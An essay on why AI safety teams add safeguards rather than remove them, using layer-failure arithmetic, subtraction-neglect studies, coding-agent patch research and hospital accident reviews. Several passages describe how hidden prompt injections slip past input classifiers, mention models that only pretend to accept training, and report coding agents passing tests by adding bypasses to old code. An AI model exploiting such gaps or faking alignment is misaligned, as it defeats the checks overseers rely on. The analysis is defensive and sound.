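# Why safety engineering teams add safeguards instead of removing them

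## Safeguards and how layers of them combine

Companies that build AI models use many protections to keep the models from causing harm. They train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, and withhold some abilities from the general public. When something goes wrong, they usually add another protection, and they rarely remove one. The question is why, and whether a company could drop or simplify some protections without making its systems less safe.

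Airport security also tends to add safeguards rather than remove them. In 2001 a British man, Richard Reid, tried to detonate bombs in his shoes aboard an American Airlines flight, and US airports began making passengers take their shoes off. This became a formal rule in 2006 (Travel Weekly, *It's official*). From 2013, passengers who paid about $78 every five years for a programme called PreCheck could keep their shoes on (Axios, *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot*, 2025). Everyone else had to remove theirs until July 2025, when Kristi Noem, as US Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule. She cited better technology and the other layers of screening the government had since added (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025).

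A *safeguard* is anything people put in place to prevent, detect or limit harm. The shoe rule was one; at an AI company, it could be a filter, a rule, a training step, a test or a human review. An AI model's *safety stack* is all the safeguards that stand between it and harm. The phrase also appears in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with that family of models. *Removal* means taking a safeguard away, as the US government did with the shoe rule in 2025. *Narrowing* means applying a safeguard to fewer cases, as PreCheck did. *Replacement* means putting another safeguard in its place.

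The system card describes a small case of replacing one safeguard with another. OpenAI had been adding cautious wording to its models' instructions to keep them from overwriting a user's data. For GPT-5.6, it trained the model itself to be cautious so that it would not have to depend on the wording. The flagship version scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites and matched it at finishing the task without overwriting anything.

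### The usual layers

A large AI company usually layers six kinds of safeguard. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The company also places written instructions ahead of the user's first message to tell the model what to avoid. Classifiers are models that label text or activity as harmful or harmless; they check the user's input and the model's output, and can trigger a block. Account monitoring detects patterns across many conversations that no single message would reveal. Human reviewers look at what the automatic checks flag, or approve an action before an AI agent carries it out. Release rules determine who gets which abilities, and when. Some developers also put watermarks or provenance tags on the output, which can help investigators after an incident, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

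Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Developers adopt it to limit the impact of any single failure, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They tend to add safeguards as their models advance. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing a model with unusually strong hacking abilities for release, that it had strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks "with each successive launch" since February. The company also acknowledged that the extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

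### The arithmetic of layers

A layer can let a harmful case through, which is a *miss*, or stop a harmless one, which is a *false block*. Adding layers reduces misses but increases false blocks.

An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. If the layers miss independently, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the next neither more nor less likely, the share of attacks that gets through is the product of the miss rates:

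m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

A harmless request has to pass every layer too. The share that the stack wrongly blocks is therefore one minus the chance of passing them all:

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

where each f is one layer's false-block rate.

Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Three independent layers then miss 0.1% of attacks and block 1.49% of harmless requests. The reduction in missed attacks seems worth the increase in blocked harmless requests, and a fourth layer seems worthwhile too, since it would cut the misses to 0.01%.

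The bargain depends on independence. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses are shared by all the layers: 1% of attacks exploit some weakness that every layer has, and only the other 9% of misses fall independently. However many layers the company adds, that 1% gets through. The share of successful attacks becomes 1% plus 9% multiplied by itself once for each layer. (A stricter version of the sum changes only the two-layer figure, from 1.81% to 1.82%.)

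| Number of layers | Attacks that get through, misses independent | Attacks that get through, a tenth of misses shared | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 1.49% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 1.99% |

When all the layers miss some of the same attacks, the first layer stops 9,000 attacks out of 10,000, and the fourth stops about seven. Nearly all the attacks that reach the fourth layer are ones that all four miss. But the fourth layer still blocks harmless requests at the same rate as the first, about 49 more in every 10,000.

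Attacks are also a small part of the traffic, so even a low rate of wrongful blocking can mean many harmless requests blocked for each attack stopped. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the first layer wrongly blocks between five and six harmless requests for each attack it stops, and the fourth blocks about 7,400 for each attack it stops. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm the attack would do. Refusing 7,400 biology questions might be justified to stop one recipe for a biological weapon, but not to stop one insult.

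All these numbers are invented. The false-block column also assumes that the layers wrongly block different harmless requests. If all four blocked the same ones, the total would stay at 0.5%, and the fourth layer's only costs would be computing and upkeep.

### Why layers fail together

Real safeguards seldom fail independently. When several of them fail together for one reason, engineers speak of a *common-cause failure*.

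*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives some plausible reasons why layers of safeguards in AI systems fail together. A company may build a classifier from the same family of models as the model it checks, so an input that fools one fools the other. Two classifiers may also have the same gap in language coverage. If the input filter cannot parse Telugu typed in Latin letters, the output filter probably cannot either. Attackers make this worse because they keep trying until an attack gets past every layer, and such an attack by definition exploits a weakness that all the layers have.

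How much each added safeguard helps depends on how correlated its failures are with those of the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add nothing.

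Dung and Mai then ask where current methods fall between those extremes. They check seven techniques for training or designing AI systems to behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that only pretends to have accepted its training. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model are three of the easiest techniques to adopt, and they share almost all their weaknesses. All three use the same basic training recipe and rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoned judgements rather than measurements. Still, it gives a reason to doubt any safety estimate that simply multiplies miss rates.

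The layer with the highest miss rate can be the wrong one to remove if its misses are independent of the other layers' misses. The three layers above let through 1.07% of attacks. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind lowers this to 1.01%, while adding one that misses half of all attacks, but independently of the others, lowers it to 0.54%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prioritize a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

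Layers also differ in which threats they can detect at all, which a single miss rate doesn't show. Darapaneni and colleagues simulate an insurance company's chatbot, using made-up detection rates. One threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text meant to override the company's instructions to the model. When the attacker types it directly into the chat, the model's own training, an input classifier and an output filter together let 6% of attempts through. When the attacker hides it in a document that the chatbot later reads, the same three layers let 42% through, because the input classifier doesn't check the document. When a user asks for a file they have no right to see, the three layers stop none of the requests, and only access controls on the files do.

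By the same formula, removing the input classifier from that system would raise the success rate of typed injections from 6% to 20%, and that of hidden injections from 42% to 44%. The classifier is therefore rather important against typed injections but nearly useless against hidden ones, so anyone deciding whether to remove it needs separate figures for each threat. Together, the two filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests in the simulation.

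### Who gains from removal and who takes the blame

Suppose a team has figures showing that the fourth layer adds little protection. Removing it would benefit the 49 users in every 10,000 whose harmless requests it blocks. Each of them loses a minute rephrasing a question and probably never learns which layer was responsible. The total time lost may be large, but no one user loses enough to complain.

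The possible harm from switching off a layer is much more specific. It would happen on a particular date, perhaps to a particular victim, and the change log would name whoever switched the layer off. The same was true of the airport shoe rule. Dropping it might save each traveller a little of an airport wait that averages about 27 minutes, according to a figure Axios cites. But if a shoe bomb had gone off a month later, everybody would have known which official had announced the change.

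The blame would often be misplaced, too. In the example with shared misses, about 94 of every 100 attacks that succeed after the fourth layer is removed would have succeeded with it still there. But an investigator looking at one of those attacks would find a recently removed safeguard, and would have to rerun the attack carefully to show that the removal made no difference. People who add a layer are much less likely to be blamed. If it blocks thousands of harmless requests, users complain about the product in general, and their complaints are seldom traced to one engineer.

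Companies also have a reason to loosen safeguards, because they know that paying customers who keep hitting refusals can switch to a competitor. When GPT-5.6 blocks a prompt, OpenAI lets the user retry it on a less capable model, and the company says it will keep reducing the effect of its safeguards on harmless users. But a company can respond to complaints by narrowing a safeguard, for example by adjusting a filter's threshold or adding an exception, without anyone having to take responsibility for removing it. The lopsided incentives alone don't establish how much fear of blame holds engineers back, which is an empirical question.

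### Three explanations

When a team adds a safeguard and removes none, there are three possible explanations. Nobody may have thought of removing one. Somebody may have thought of it but not proposed it, for career, legal or reputational reasons. Or somebody may have considered it and rightly rejected it because the safeguard was worth keeping. All three look the same from outside because the safeguard stays in each case. The first two call for different remedies, and the third needs none.

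*Subtraction neglect* is psychologists' term for the tendency to search for changes that add something and so miss changes that take something away. If this is why a team doesn't remove safeguards, the minutes should show no rejected proposals to remove one, and nobody should be complaining privately that one is useless. The best test is to remind the same people, with the same bosses and lawyers, that removal is an option by asking whether anything could come out. If good candidates appear and nobody minds proposing them, the team just hadn't been looking for safeguards to remove.

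If incentives are what stop people from proposing removals, reminding them to consider removing safeguards should change little, because they already have candidates in mind. They name them over lunch or in an anonymous survey but leave them out of formal proposals. Moving the blame for a bad removal away from the individual should help, for instance by having a committee sign for the decision or getting a regulator to accept the removal in advance. If removals then jumped without any new information about the safeguards, that would be strong evidence that incentives were the cause.

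A team that rejects a proposal to remove a safeguard for sound reasons should also have records of the proposal, an estimate or test of the extra harm, and the decision with its reasons. These records should date from the time of the decision, because it is easy to write a justification afterwards for something nobody examined. Evidence from places that removed the safeguard is even better, because if harm rose there, the teams that kept it were right.

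If no harm occurs soon after a safeguard is removed, that is only weak evidence that the safeguard was unnecessary, because serious harm is rare. A deliberate test can also mislead. A tester who ran 1,000 attacks against the four-layer stack above, with and without the fourth layer, would have about an even chance of finding none that only the fourth layer stopped. With 10,000 attacks, the tester should expect to find about seven.

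One of these causes can also lead to another. A team that expects blame for removing safeguards may stop looking for ones to remove, and a few years later its newer members may never think to look.

Public evidence doesn't settle why the shoe rule lasted so long. Officials hadn't overlooked the option of removing it, since Michigan Public calls it one of the most despised rules at US checkpoints, and by 2013 they had already decided that some passengers could skip it. By the official account, they had sound reasons to keep the rule until the scanners and the other layers were good enough. But Travel Weekly points out that many other countries had already dropped the requirement as their technology improved, so American officials may have waited longer than the machines required. An internal assessment from 2015, for example, could settle the question. The officials were right to wait if that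 year's scanners missed explosives in shoes, but if the scanners caught them, fear of blame becomes the likelier reason the rule lasted another ten years.

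## Experiments on overlooking removal

A laboratory experiment can show the effect of a well-timed reminder, which the history of the airport shoe rule can't. Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) ran several such experiments at the University of Virginia and published them in *Nature* as *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. Their paper started the current research on subtraction neglect.

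### What people do without a reminder

The team first had 1,585 participants work on eight problems that they could solve by adding or removing things, such as editing a travel itinerary or making a pattern symmetrical, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. In every task, most people added.

The grid task is an example of people neglecting removal. Participants see a pattern of green and white squares and can click a square to flip its colour. Shape of Code's *Evolution has selected humans to prefer adding new features* (2025) describes a grid with an extra block of four green squares in the upper left corner. Participants can make the pattern symmetrical by copying the block into the other three corners, which takes twelve clicks, or by clearing it, which takes four. Of 94 participants, 73 added squares, 18 removed them, and three moved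 squares around without changing the total.

The team also counted real suggestions made to a new university president, who had asked how the university could better serve its students and community. Only 11% involved removing an existing rule, practice or programme.

In UVA Today's *New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More*, Leidy Klotz, the engineer on the team, says the only good examples they found of removal coming naturally involved something really weird, like a grilled cheese sandwich with liver in it.

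None of these counts shows that anyone overlooked removal. The participants may have considered it and preferred their additions, and the people writing to the president may have had good reasons not to propose closing someone's department. To distinguish overlooking removal from rejecting it, the team needed an experiment that changed only whether removal came to mind.

### The Lego roof

On a crowded university quad, the researchers offered 197 passers-by a dollar to make the roof of a Lego structure strong enough to hold a masonry brick. A figurine stood on a platform in front of a wide pillar. A single block on one corner of the pillar held up the flat roof, which would collapse onto the figurine under a weight.

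Most people first thought of putting more blocks under the roof. Each one cost 10 cents, so someone who added three earned 70 cents. The better solution was to take out the corner block and let the roof rest flat on the pillar, which still left room for the figurine and cost nothing.

Everyone was told that each added piece would cost 10 cents, and half were also told that removing pieces was free. Of the 99 people who got that reminder, 60 (61%) removed the block, compared with 40 of the 98 who didn't get it (41%).

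When the researchers quizzed them, both groups knew that removal was free, so the reminder gave people no new information. Someone who had already considered taking out the block and decided against it, perhaps because it looked risky, had no obvious reason to change her mind, but the reminder could make someone think of removal who hadn't before. The result therefore suggests that people overlooked removal rather than rejecting it.

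Overlooking removal doesn't explain everyone's choice. Of the 99 people who got the reminder, 39 still didn't remove the block. The reminder changed the behavior of about a third of the people who would otherwise have left it in place. The others may have ignored the reminder, failed to notice that particular block, or thought that adding was the better repair. With about 100 people in each group, the true effect of the reminder could plausibly be anything from 6 to 33 percentage points.

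Two other manipulations support the same conclusion without mentioning removal. Participants who did three practice grids before a grid on which removal was the better solution were more likely to remove squares than those who went straight to the test. Millisecond's *Adams Task*, a version of the task for other laboratories, keeps this comparison. In other experiments, participants removed less when they had to deal with a distraction while they worked. Distraction makes people more likely to settle for the first answer they think of, which is usually an addition, even though removal is no worse an answer than before.

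### Rival explanations

*Nature* published a commentary alongside the paper. In *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving*, Meyvis and Yoon (2021) accept that participants failed to consider removal, but suggest that other things also discourage it. People may expect less credit for removing something, or worry about upsetting those who depend on it. They may not want to waste the effort that went into making it. They may assume that existing parts are there for a reason, or that whoever asks for changes wants additions.

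Wanting credit, fear of upsetting colleagues and reluctance to waste earlier work can't explain much of the Lego result. The passers-by hadn't built the structure and earned more by removing the corner block, and nobody's job depended on it. But those motives could easily explain the letters to the university president, so the 11% figure is poor evidence that people overlook removal.

The last two suggestions are harder to rule out. A passer-by could have thought the corner block was a fixed part of the puzzle, or that the researchers wanted to see some building. Hearing that removal was free might then have served as permission, even for someone who knew the rule. The practice result counts against this, since the practice grids came with no such permission. The distraction result fits either account, because Meyvis and Yoon expect people to question their assumptions only after some reflection.

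In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) make the more basic objection that the experiments pushed people towards adding from the start. The instructions always used the order "add or subtract". In the first three experiments, the group without a reminder was told about adding pieces but not about removing them. Even the supposedly neutral verbs were more closely associated with adding. In a statistical analysis of word meanings, "improve" had a similarity score of 0.22 with "addition" and 0.03 with "subtraction".

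They also criticise the materials, arguing that the figurine drew people's eyes to the front of the structure, where they could only add. The grids were 63% white on average, so the green squares looked like the object and the white ones like background. Turning a square green counts as adding only if people see the grid that way. On this account, the reminder worked because people in the other group had already heard about adding, and subtraction was the only new information in the reminder.

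This is a good argument about why people add by default, and it casts doubt on the size of the effect. But it doesn't show that people considered removal and rejected it. People who never think of taking a piece out because they were told only about the price of extra pieces have still overlooked removal. Fischer and colleagues also concede that the mostly white grids don't explain the effect of distraction. Real requests, too, often mention only adding. After an incident, for example, a manager might ask, "What are we putting in place to stop this happening again?"

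### Replications and training

Fillon, Souchet and Girandola (2022) repeated part of the work in *People overlook subtractive change*. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, counts their replication as a success because participants produced 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. This ratio has the same weakness as the letters to the president, since there may have been more good things to add. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) report in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* that reminding people about removal worked again, which is more telling than the ratio.

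Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) tested the wording objection in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*. They told some Lego builders that they could "add or take away" bricks and others that they could "take away or add" them. They also turned the structure round for some people. Neither change made a detectable difference. But at most 77 people did the task, so the study had less than an even chance of detecting a wording effect as large as the 20-point effect of the original reminder.

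Their other results are mixed. Adults showed no preference for adding on grids designed to favour neither strategy. In the Lego task, participants seemed to neglect pure removal only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed with those who only added. Children aged nine and ten added more than adults did on the grids, and Swedish adults tended to remove more than Americans, though not on every pattern. So the habit of adding varies in strength, but with about 25 to 30 adults from each country, it is hard to say much more.

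Uhler and colleagues tested far more people, 1,339 across two studies, and found a fairly weak preference for adding, with 57% of answers adding in the first study and 54% in the second. When removal was the more efficient solution, between 50% and 71% of people removed, a higher share than among the passers-by who got no reminder. One likely reason is that the grid instructions reminded people of removal by describing how to switch squares in both directions. The researchers also excluded about 60% of the people who tried the grid, some for clicking away from the page, and those who remained may have been unusually careful.

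In *Subtract to solve*, a pilot study with 59 students in Naples, Neroni (2025) tried to train people out of overlooking removal. One group practised on five grids where removing took fewer clicks than adding. Another took a timed word-sorting test that measured how strongly they associated adding with pleasant things, then read feedback about their own bias. A control group took an unrelated test about gender. On the final grid, 37% of the practice group mainly added, compared with 45% of the feedback group and 55% of the control group.

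The groups ranked in the order we would expect if training worked, but the best and worst differed by only about four people, and the difference in strategy was far from statistically significant (p = 0.52). The practice group did finish significantly faster. Both trained groups also found the shortest solution about three times as often as the control group, although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The abstract concludes that both kinds of training can reduce reliance on adding, but these numbers don't support that strong a claim.

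Experience can also teach people to add rather than remove. Juvrud and colleagues had adults play a computer game in which they opened doors either by putting blocks on a detector or by taking them off. In a final room where either method worked, players tended to use the one that had worked before. An engineer who has spent years closing incident reports by adding checks has had similar training.

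### Language models

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so the models could have picked up the same habit. Uhler and colleagues gave their two tasks to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The first was to describe how to make a four-by-four grid symmetrical with as few switches as possible. The second was to edit a summary of a newspaper article. The researchers made removal the easier option in the second task by requiring an editor to cut at least six words or add at least 18.

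The table gives the share of answers that added.

| Study and task | Who answered | Adding and removing equally efficient | Removing more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, grid | People | 66% | 29% |
| First study, grid | GPT-4 | 54% | 69% |
| First study, summary | People | 57% | 39% |
| First study, summary | GPT-4 | 78% | 91% |
| Second study, grid | People | 69% | 40% |
| Second study, grid | GPT-4o | 96% | 96% |
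| Second study, summary | People | 63% | 50% |
| Second study, summary | GPT-4o | 99% | 94% |

When removing was more efficient, people added less but GPT-4 added more. GPT-4o nearly always added, regardless of the puzzle. Overall, 71% of GPT-4's answers and 96% of GPT-4o's were additive. Asking the models to "improve" a summary, rather than to edit or change it, made them more likely to add.

These figures are weak evidence because the models did very badly on the puzzles. GPT-4 got 8 of 340 grids right, and if a model can't make a grid symmetrical, it is hard to say that it is biased toward one way of doing so. GPT-4o gives better evidence because it got about two-thirds of the grids right when it drew its answer. Of those correct answers, 95% added squares, compared with 47% of people's correct answers, so poor performance doesn't explain the whole difference between models and people.

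An earlier study, *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024), showed how much the habit varies between models. It asked several models how to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 of its answers, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98% of its valid answers. When asked to improve its own summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened them 98% of the time. A thousand answers from one model are much less informative than answers from a thousand people, since they may all reflect a single quirk of that model.

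Their soup experiment looks more like a stack of safeguards. When asked to improve a soup with five ingredients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added something. With 50 ingredients, including radishes, tofu and pumpkin, it suggested removing something in nearly every answer. However, 87% of the answers also added something else, and just 11% suggested only removals.

### Coding agents

In a newer study, *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches, or sets of code changes, from five leading models with those of human developers. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which a patch counts as a solution if the software's tests pass. On problems that all five models solved, the models left in place between 28% and 35% of what the developer had deleted in an average task.

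In 29% of passing patches, the models kept the old code and added a condition to bypass it. In the most common version, the new condition handles the case in the bug report and the old code still handles everything else.

The ordinary tests rarely check whether old code is gone, so the researchers added a check for this to 34 problems in which the developer had deleted a lot of code. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts, and 41.9% with the extra check.

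Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the old code in isn't always a mistake, and a cautious programmer might do it on purpose. To test whether models can delete code when that is the whole job, they collected 200 such tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the twelve models, at 79%, and the weakest scored 18%.

A further instruction to delete the code and not work around it changed success rates by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. The Lego reminder had a very different effect, but these models had already been instructed to delete something. Giving them the exact lines raised success by between 6.5 and 31.5 points. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one task in five, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. This part of the study is therefore evidence of clumsy deletion, not of subtraction neglect.

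Adding about 12,800 examples of deletion to a small model's training data raised its success rate on the deletion tasks from 6.5% to 13.7%. It also raised the share of tasks in which the model deleted too much, from 10.6% to 16.8%.

A larger study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, reports better results for agent-written code. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), of Microsoft, took 7,660 successful patches from 18 recent models, undid one block of changes at a time, and reran the tests to see whether the block was needed. The typical model's patches on SWE-bench Verified changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' did, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. In the average patch, 89% of the code blocks were necessary, compared with 86% for developers. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, most of the extra edits were code, but the agents still did about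 as well as developers.

A stricter check reverses the comparison on SWE-bench Verified and puts developers 4.5 points ahead. But this check favours developers, because it also counts a block as needed if undoing it removes behaviour found in the developer's patch.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Goel and colleagues ask whether the code an agent added was necessary, while Ebrahimi and colleagues ask whether the agent removed what it should have. If an agent leaves an obsolete rule in place and writes an exception to it, Goel and colleagues would count the exception as necessary because the tests fail without it. They would not count the obsolete rule, because the agent never touched it.

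Researchers disagree about where the unneeded code comes from. *TRIM* (2026) reports that agents often leave exploratory changes in their final patches. But Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks of code while exploring or debugging, and most of the rest while writing the fix. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two AI models to judge why some patches were longer than the developers'. The models attributed the extra length to overly defensive code in 20–30% of cases, and to wordy code or changes beyond the task much more often.

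This matters to any company whose safeguards are partly software written largely by AI. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to stop a filter from blocking harmless chemistry questions. The agent can pass every test by adding an exception and leaving the old rule in place. The next engineer then has to read both and work out whether the old rule still does anything. After a few years of such patches, each of which would look reasonable on its own, the filter may have dozens of exceptions to a rule that nobody ever decided to keep.

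Asking agents to tidy up afterwards helps only partly. When Goel and colleagues had agents audit their own changes, the agents found 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed. Automatic pruning that used only tests the agent could see caught 67% of the unneeded code but broke 11% of the patches. That breakage rate might be acceptable for a web page, but not for code that controls whether someone gets instructions for making a nerve agent.

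### What carries over to safety teams

None of these experiments tested professional safety engineers or used a safety task. The participants were mostly passers-by, students, children and people recruited online, and they spent a few minutes on a problem they had never seen. Engineers who maintain a filter know it far better than the participants knew their problems. They may be better at spotting parts it doesn't need, or they may be so used to it that they no longer look for them.

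Still, the passers-by had no careers to protect and stood to gain money, yet many missed the removal. So a team could overlook a useless safeguard even if nobody feared blame for removing it. Reminding a team that removal is an option takes almost no effort, and it would help whether people had forgotten about removal or thought it unwelcome. The distraction experiments also suggest that the days after an incident are a bad time to look for safeguards to remove, because everyone is busy and under pressure.

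People readily remove what looks out of place, like the liver in the sandwich, but a redundant safeguard looks like all the others. A fourth classifier that catches almost nothing the first three miss still has a sensible name, an owner and a dashboard. Uhler and colleagues' participants removed more when removal was visibly the more efficient solution, so a team would probably find more candidates for removal if it could see what each safeguard catches and the burden it adds.

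The scoring in these experiments is the hardest part to apply to safety engineering. The Lego roof task had a known best answer, and so did the grid tasks, which could be solved in a minimum number of clicks. When the reminder led more people to remove the block, they did better by definition. Nobody knows the best answer for a stack of safeguards. If a reminder doubled the number of removals, the system could become simpler, or it could lose the one layer that stops a rare and terrible attack.

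Even good tests can mislead engineers about what is safe to remove. The ordinary software tests marked 33% of the human developers' own code blocks as unneeded, but the figure fell to 3% when Goel and colleagues also checked how the program behaved. A *leave-one-out test*, which switches off one safeguard at a time to measure what it adds, could also make a safeguard look unneeded if the test's attacks don't cover the cases that safeguard exists for. It can also make two safeguards that do the same job both look useless, because when one is off, the other still does the job.

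In a more relevant experiment, researchers would give safety engineers a simulated system with layered safeguards, some redundant and others essential, and remind only half of the engineers that they may remove safeguards. The researchers would then count the essential safeguards each group removed, as well as the redundant ones.

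## What accident reviews recommend

Hospitals formally investigate serious accidents, and researchers have counted the resulting recommendations, so there is a good record of what people propose after something goes wrong.

### How hospitals investigate accidents

The usual method of accident review is *root cause analysis*. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required it after events such as a patient's death or permanent harm to a patient. Investigators work out what happened and why, then propose changes to stop it happening again. In *Root cause analysis gone wrong*, Peerally and Dixon-Woods list some of the tools investigators use, including interviews, "fishbone" diagrams that sort possible causes into branches, and the "five whys", which means asking why something happened, then why that happened, and so on about five times.

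*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes how accident reviews worked at a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State. Someone from the quality office led a team of six to eight people, including senior doctors and nurses from each department involved. The team had 30 to 60 days to complete the review. It met once or twice, usually interviewed the staff concerned, and agreed the final report by email and phone. The report then went to the hospital's risk committee, to a committee of its board, and to the state.

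### Strong and weak remedies

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, ranks remedies in an *action hierarchy*. Strong remedies, such as altering a building, standardising equipment or simplifying a process, depend less on people changing their behaviour. New policies, warnings and training are weak because they work only if staff remember and act on them.

These grades are predictions about types of remedy, and they can be assigned without measuring whether a particular remedy worked. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) used the hierarchy to grade recommendations from 36 public health services in Victoria, Australia, and used "strong" to mean "more likely to be effective and sustainable". Kellogg and colleagues say that no trial has tested root cause analysis or the solutions it produces.

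A strong remedy can also add a safeguard. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025) gives an example involving the criteria for when hospital staff must call an emergency team to a patient. The remedy was to change the electronic medical records software so that only fairly senior doctors could authorise changes to those criteria. This is strong because the software enforces it, but it adds an approval step.

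Simplifying a process is the action in the hierarchy closest to removing safeguards, though the steps removed may not be safeguards. *From safety science to operational reality* (2026) places engineering and "elimination" controls at the strong end of the hierarchy, but elimination here means getting rid of a hazard. A hospital that stops keeping a dangerous concentrated drug on its wards has eliminated a hazard, but the old rules for handling the drug stay in the manual until somebody withdraws them.

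### What the investigators recommended

Kellogg and colleagues read all 302 root cause analyses that the New York hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them the investigators proposed nothing, so most of these accidents didn't lead to a new rule. The other 106 reviews produced 499 recommendations. (The paper's abstract says 731, but its percentages fit only the lower number.)

| Recommendation | Number | Share |
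|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Changing a process | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reminding staff of an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Changing a policy | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 34 | 6.8% |
| Changing forms and paperwork | 28 | 5.6% |
| Eight other types | 119 | 23.8% |

None of the 14 types is removal. The researchers created the categories as they read, so if investigators had often proposed removing things, a category for it would probably have appeared.

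Still, the researchers didn't count removals separately, and some could be among the changes to processes, policies and forms, which make up about a third of the total. Both process changes the paper describes in detail were additions. One was a written procedure for deciding whether an intensive-care patient is stable enough to be moved for a scan. The other was a request for surgeons and radiologists to agree on which part of the body to X-ray when looking for a lost sponge.

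Other studies suggest that this hospital was typical. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care* (2023), a review of earlier research, classed less than 7% of the recommendations it collected as strong. The strong class includes simplifying processes, so simplifications must also have made up less than 7%, unless the coders put some of them in other classes. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* (2024) found that most proposals were weak, vague or lacking any specific action.

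### How the method limits the remedy

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a 2009 paper by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, describes how accident investigators' methods direct their attention to certain kinds of cause, and how the remedies then address the causes they find.

Peerally and colleagues (2016) make a similar complaint about root cause analysis. The name implies that an accident has one or a few root causes, and tools such as timelines and the five whys encourage investigators to tell a simple story in which one thing led to the next. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, counted 504 root causes in 214 reports from Hong Kong's public hospitals, or about 2.4 per report.

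In one of the New York cases, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators decided that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written" and that human error had played a part, so they proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Asking "why" repeatedly leads from the sponge to the wrong count, and then to whoever miscounted. To find something to remove, the investigators would have had to ask a different question, such as what else the staff had to do while counting. If two checklists required the same information, dropping one might have improved the count more than another reminder.

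Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a useful remedy for forgetting might reduce how much staff have to remember. But a team looking for the missing step in a chain of events has little reason to examine steps that everybody carried out correctly.

Investigations also start from a biased sample. A hospital investigates when a patient is harmed, which usually means that a safeguard missed something, but not when a redundant form takes ten minutes of every nurse's shift. Even fair investigators would therefore find many reasons to add safeguards and few to remove them. The exceptions are accidents that a safeguard helped to cause, such as when staff have seen so many useless alerts that they ignore a real one. An AI company that investigates harmful answers but not wrongful refusals would have the same bias.

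The reports don't show whether the investigators overlooked removal or kept quiet about it, because they contain only what the teams proposed, and the researchers had no record of what the teams discussed and rejected. A team writing to state officials about a patient's death may well hesitate to recommend fewer checks, even when the idea is sensible. The decisions behind the airport shoe rule are better documented.

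### From one bomb to a general rule

On 23 December 2001, the day after Richard Reid's attempted shoe bombing, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to add random shoe inspections to their existing baggage checks, according to a timeline from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers. The TSA and the airlines also asked passengers to remove their shoes voluntarily, as Yamat (2026) recounts in *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here’s how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*.

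Shoe screening took almost five years to become a general rule. On 10 August 2006, British officials announced that they had foiled a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives in drinks bottles. In response, the TSA banned liquids from the cabin. It also made shoe screening mandatory that day because the threat level had risen, according to its page *All Shoes Must Be Screened*.

A TSA (2006) press release from 13 August gives a slightly different account, saying the agency would "now" require all passengers to remove their shoes, to make screening more efficient and "eliminate confusion". Perhaps the agency ordered screening on the 10th and settled the details three days later. Either way, part of the reason for the rule was that a single requirement was easier to explain than a voluntary system in which some passengers took their shoes off and others didn't.

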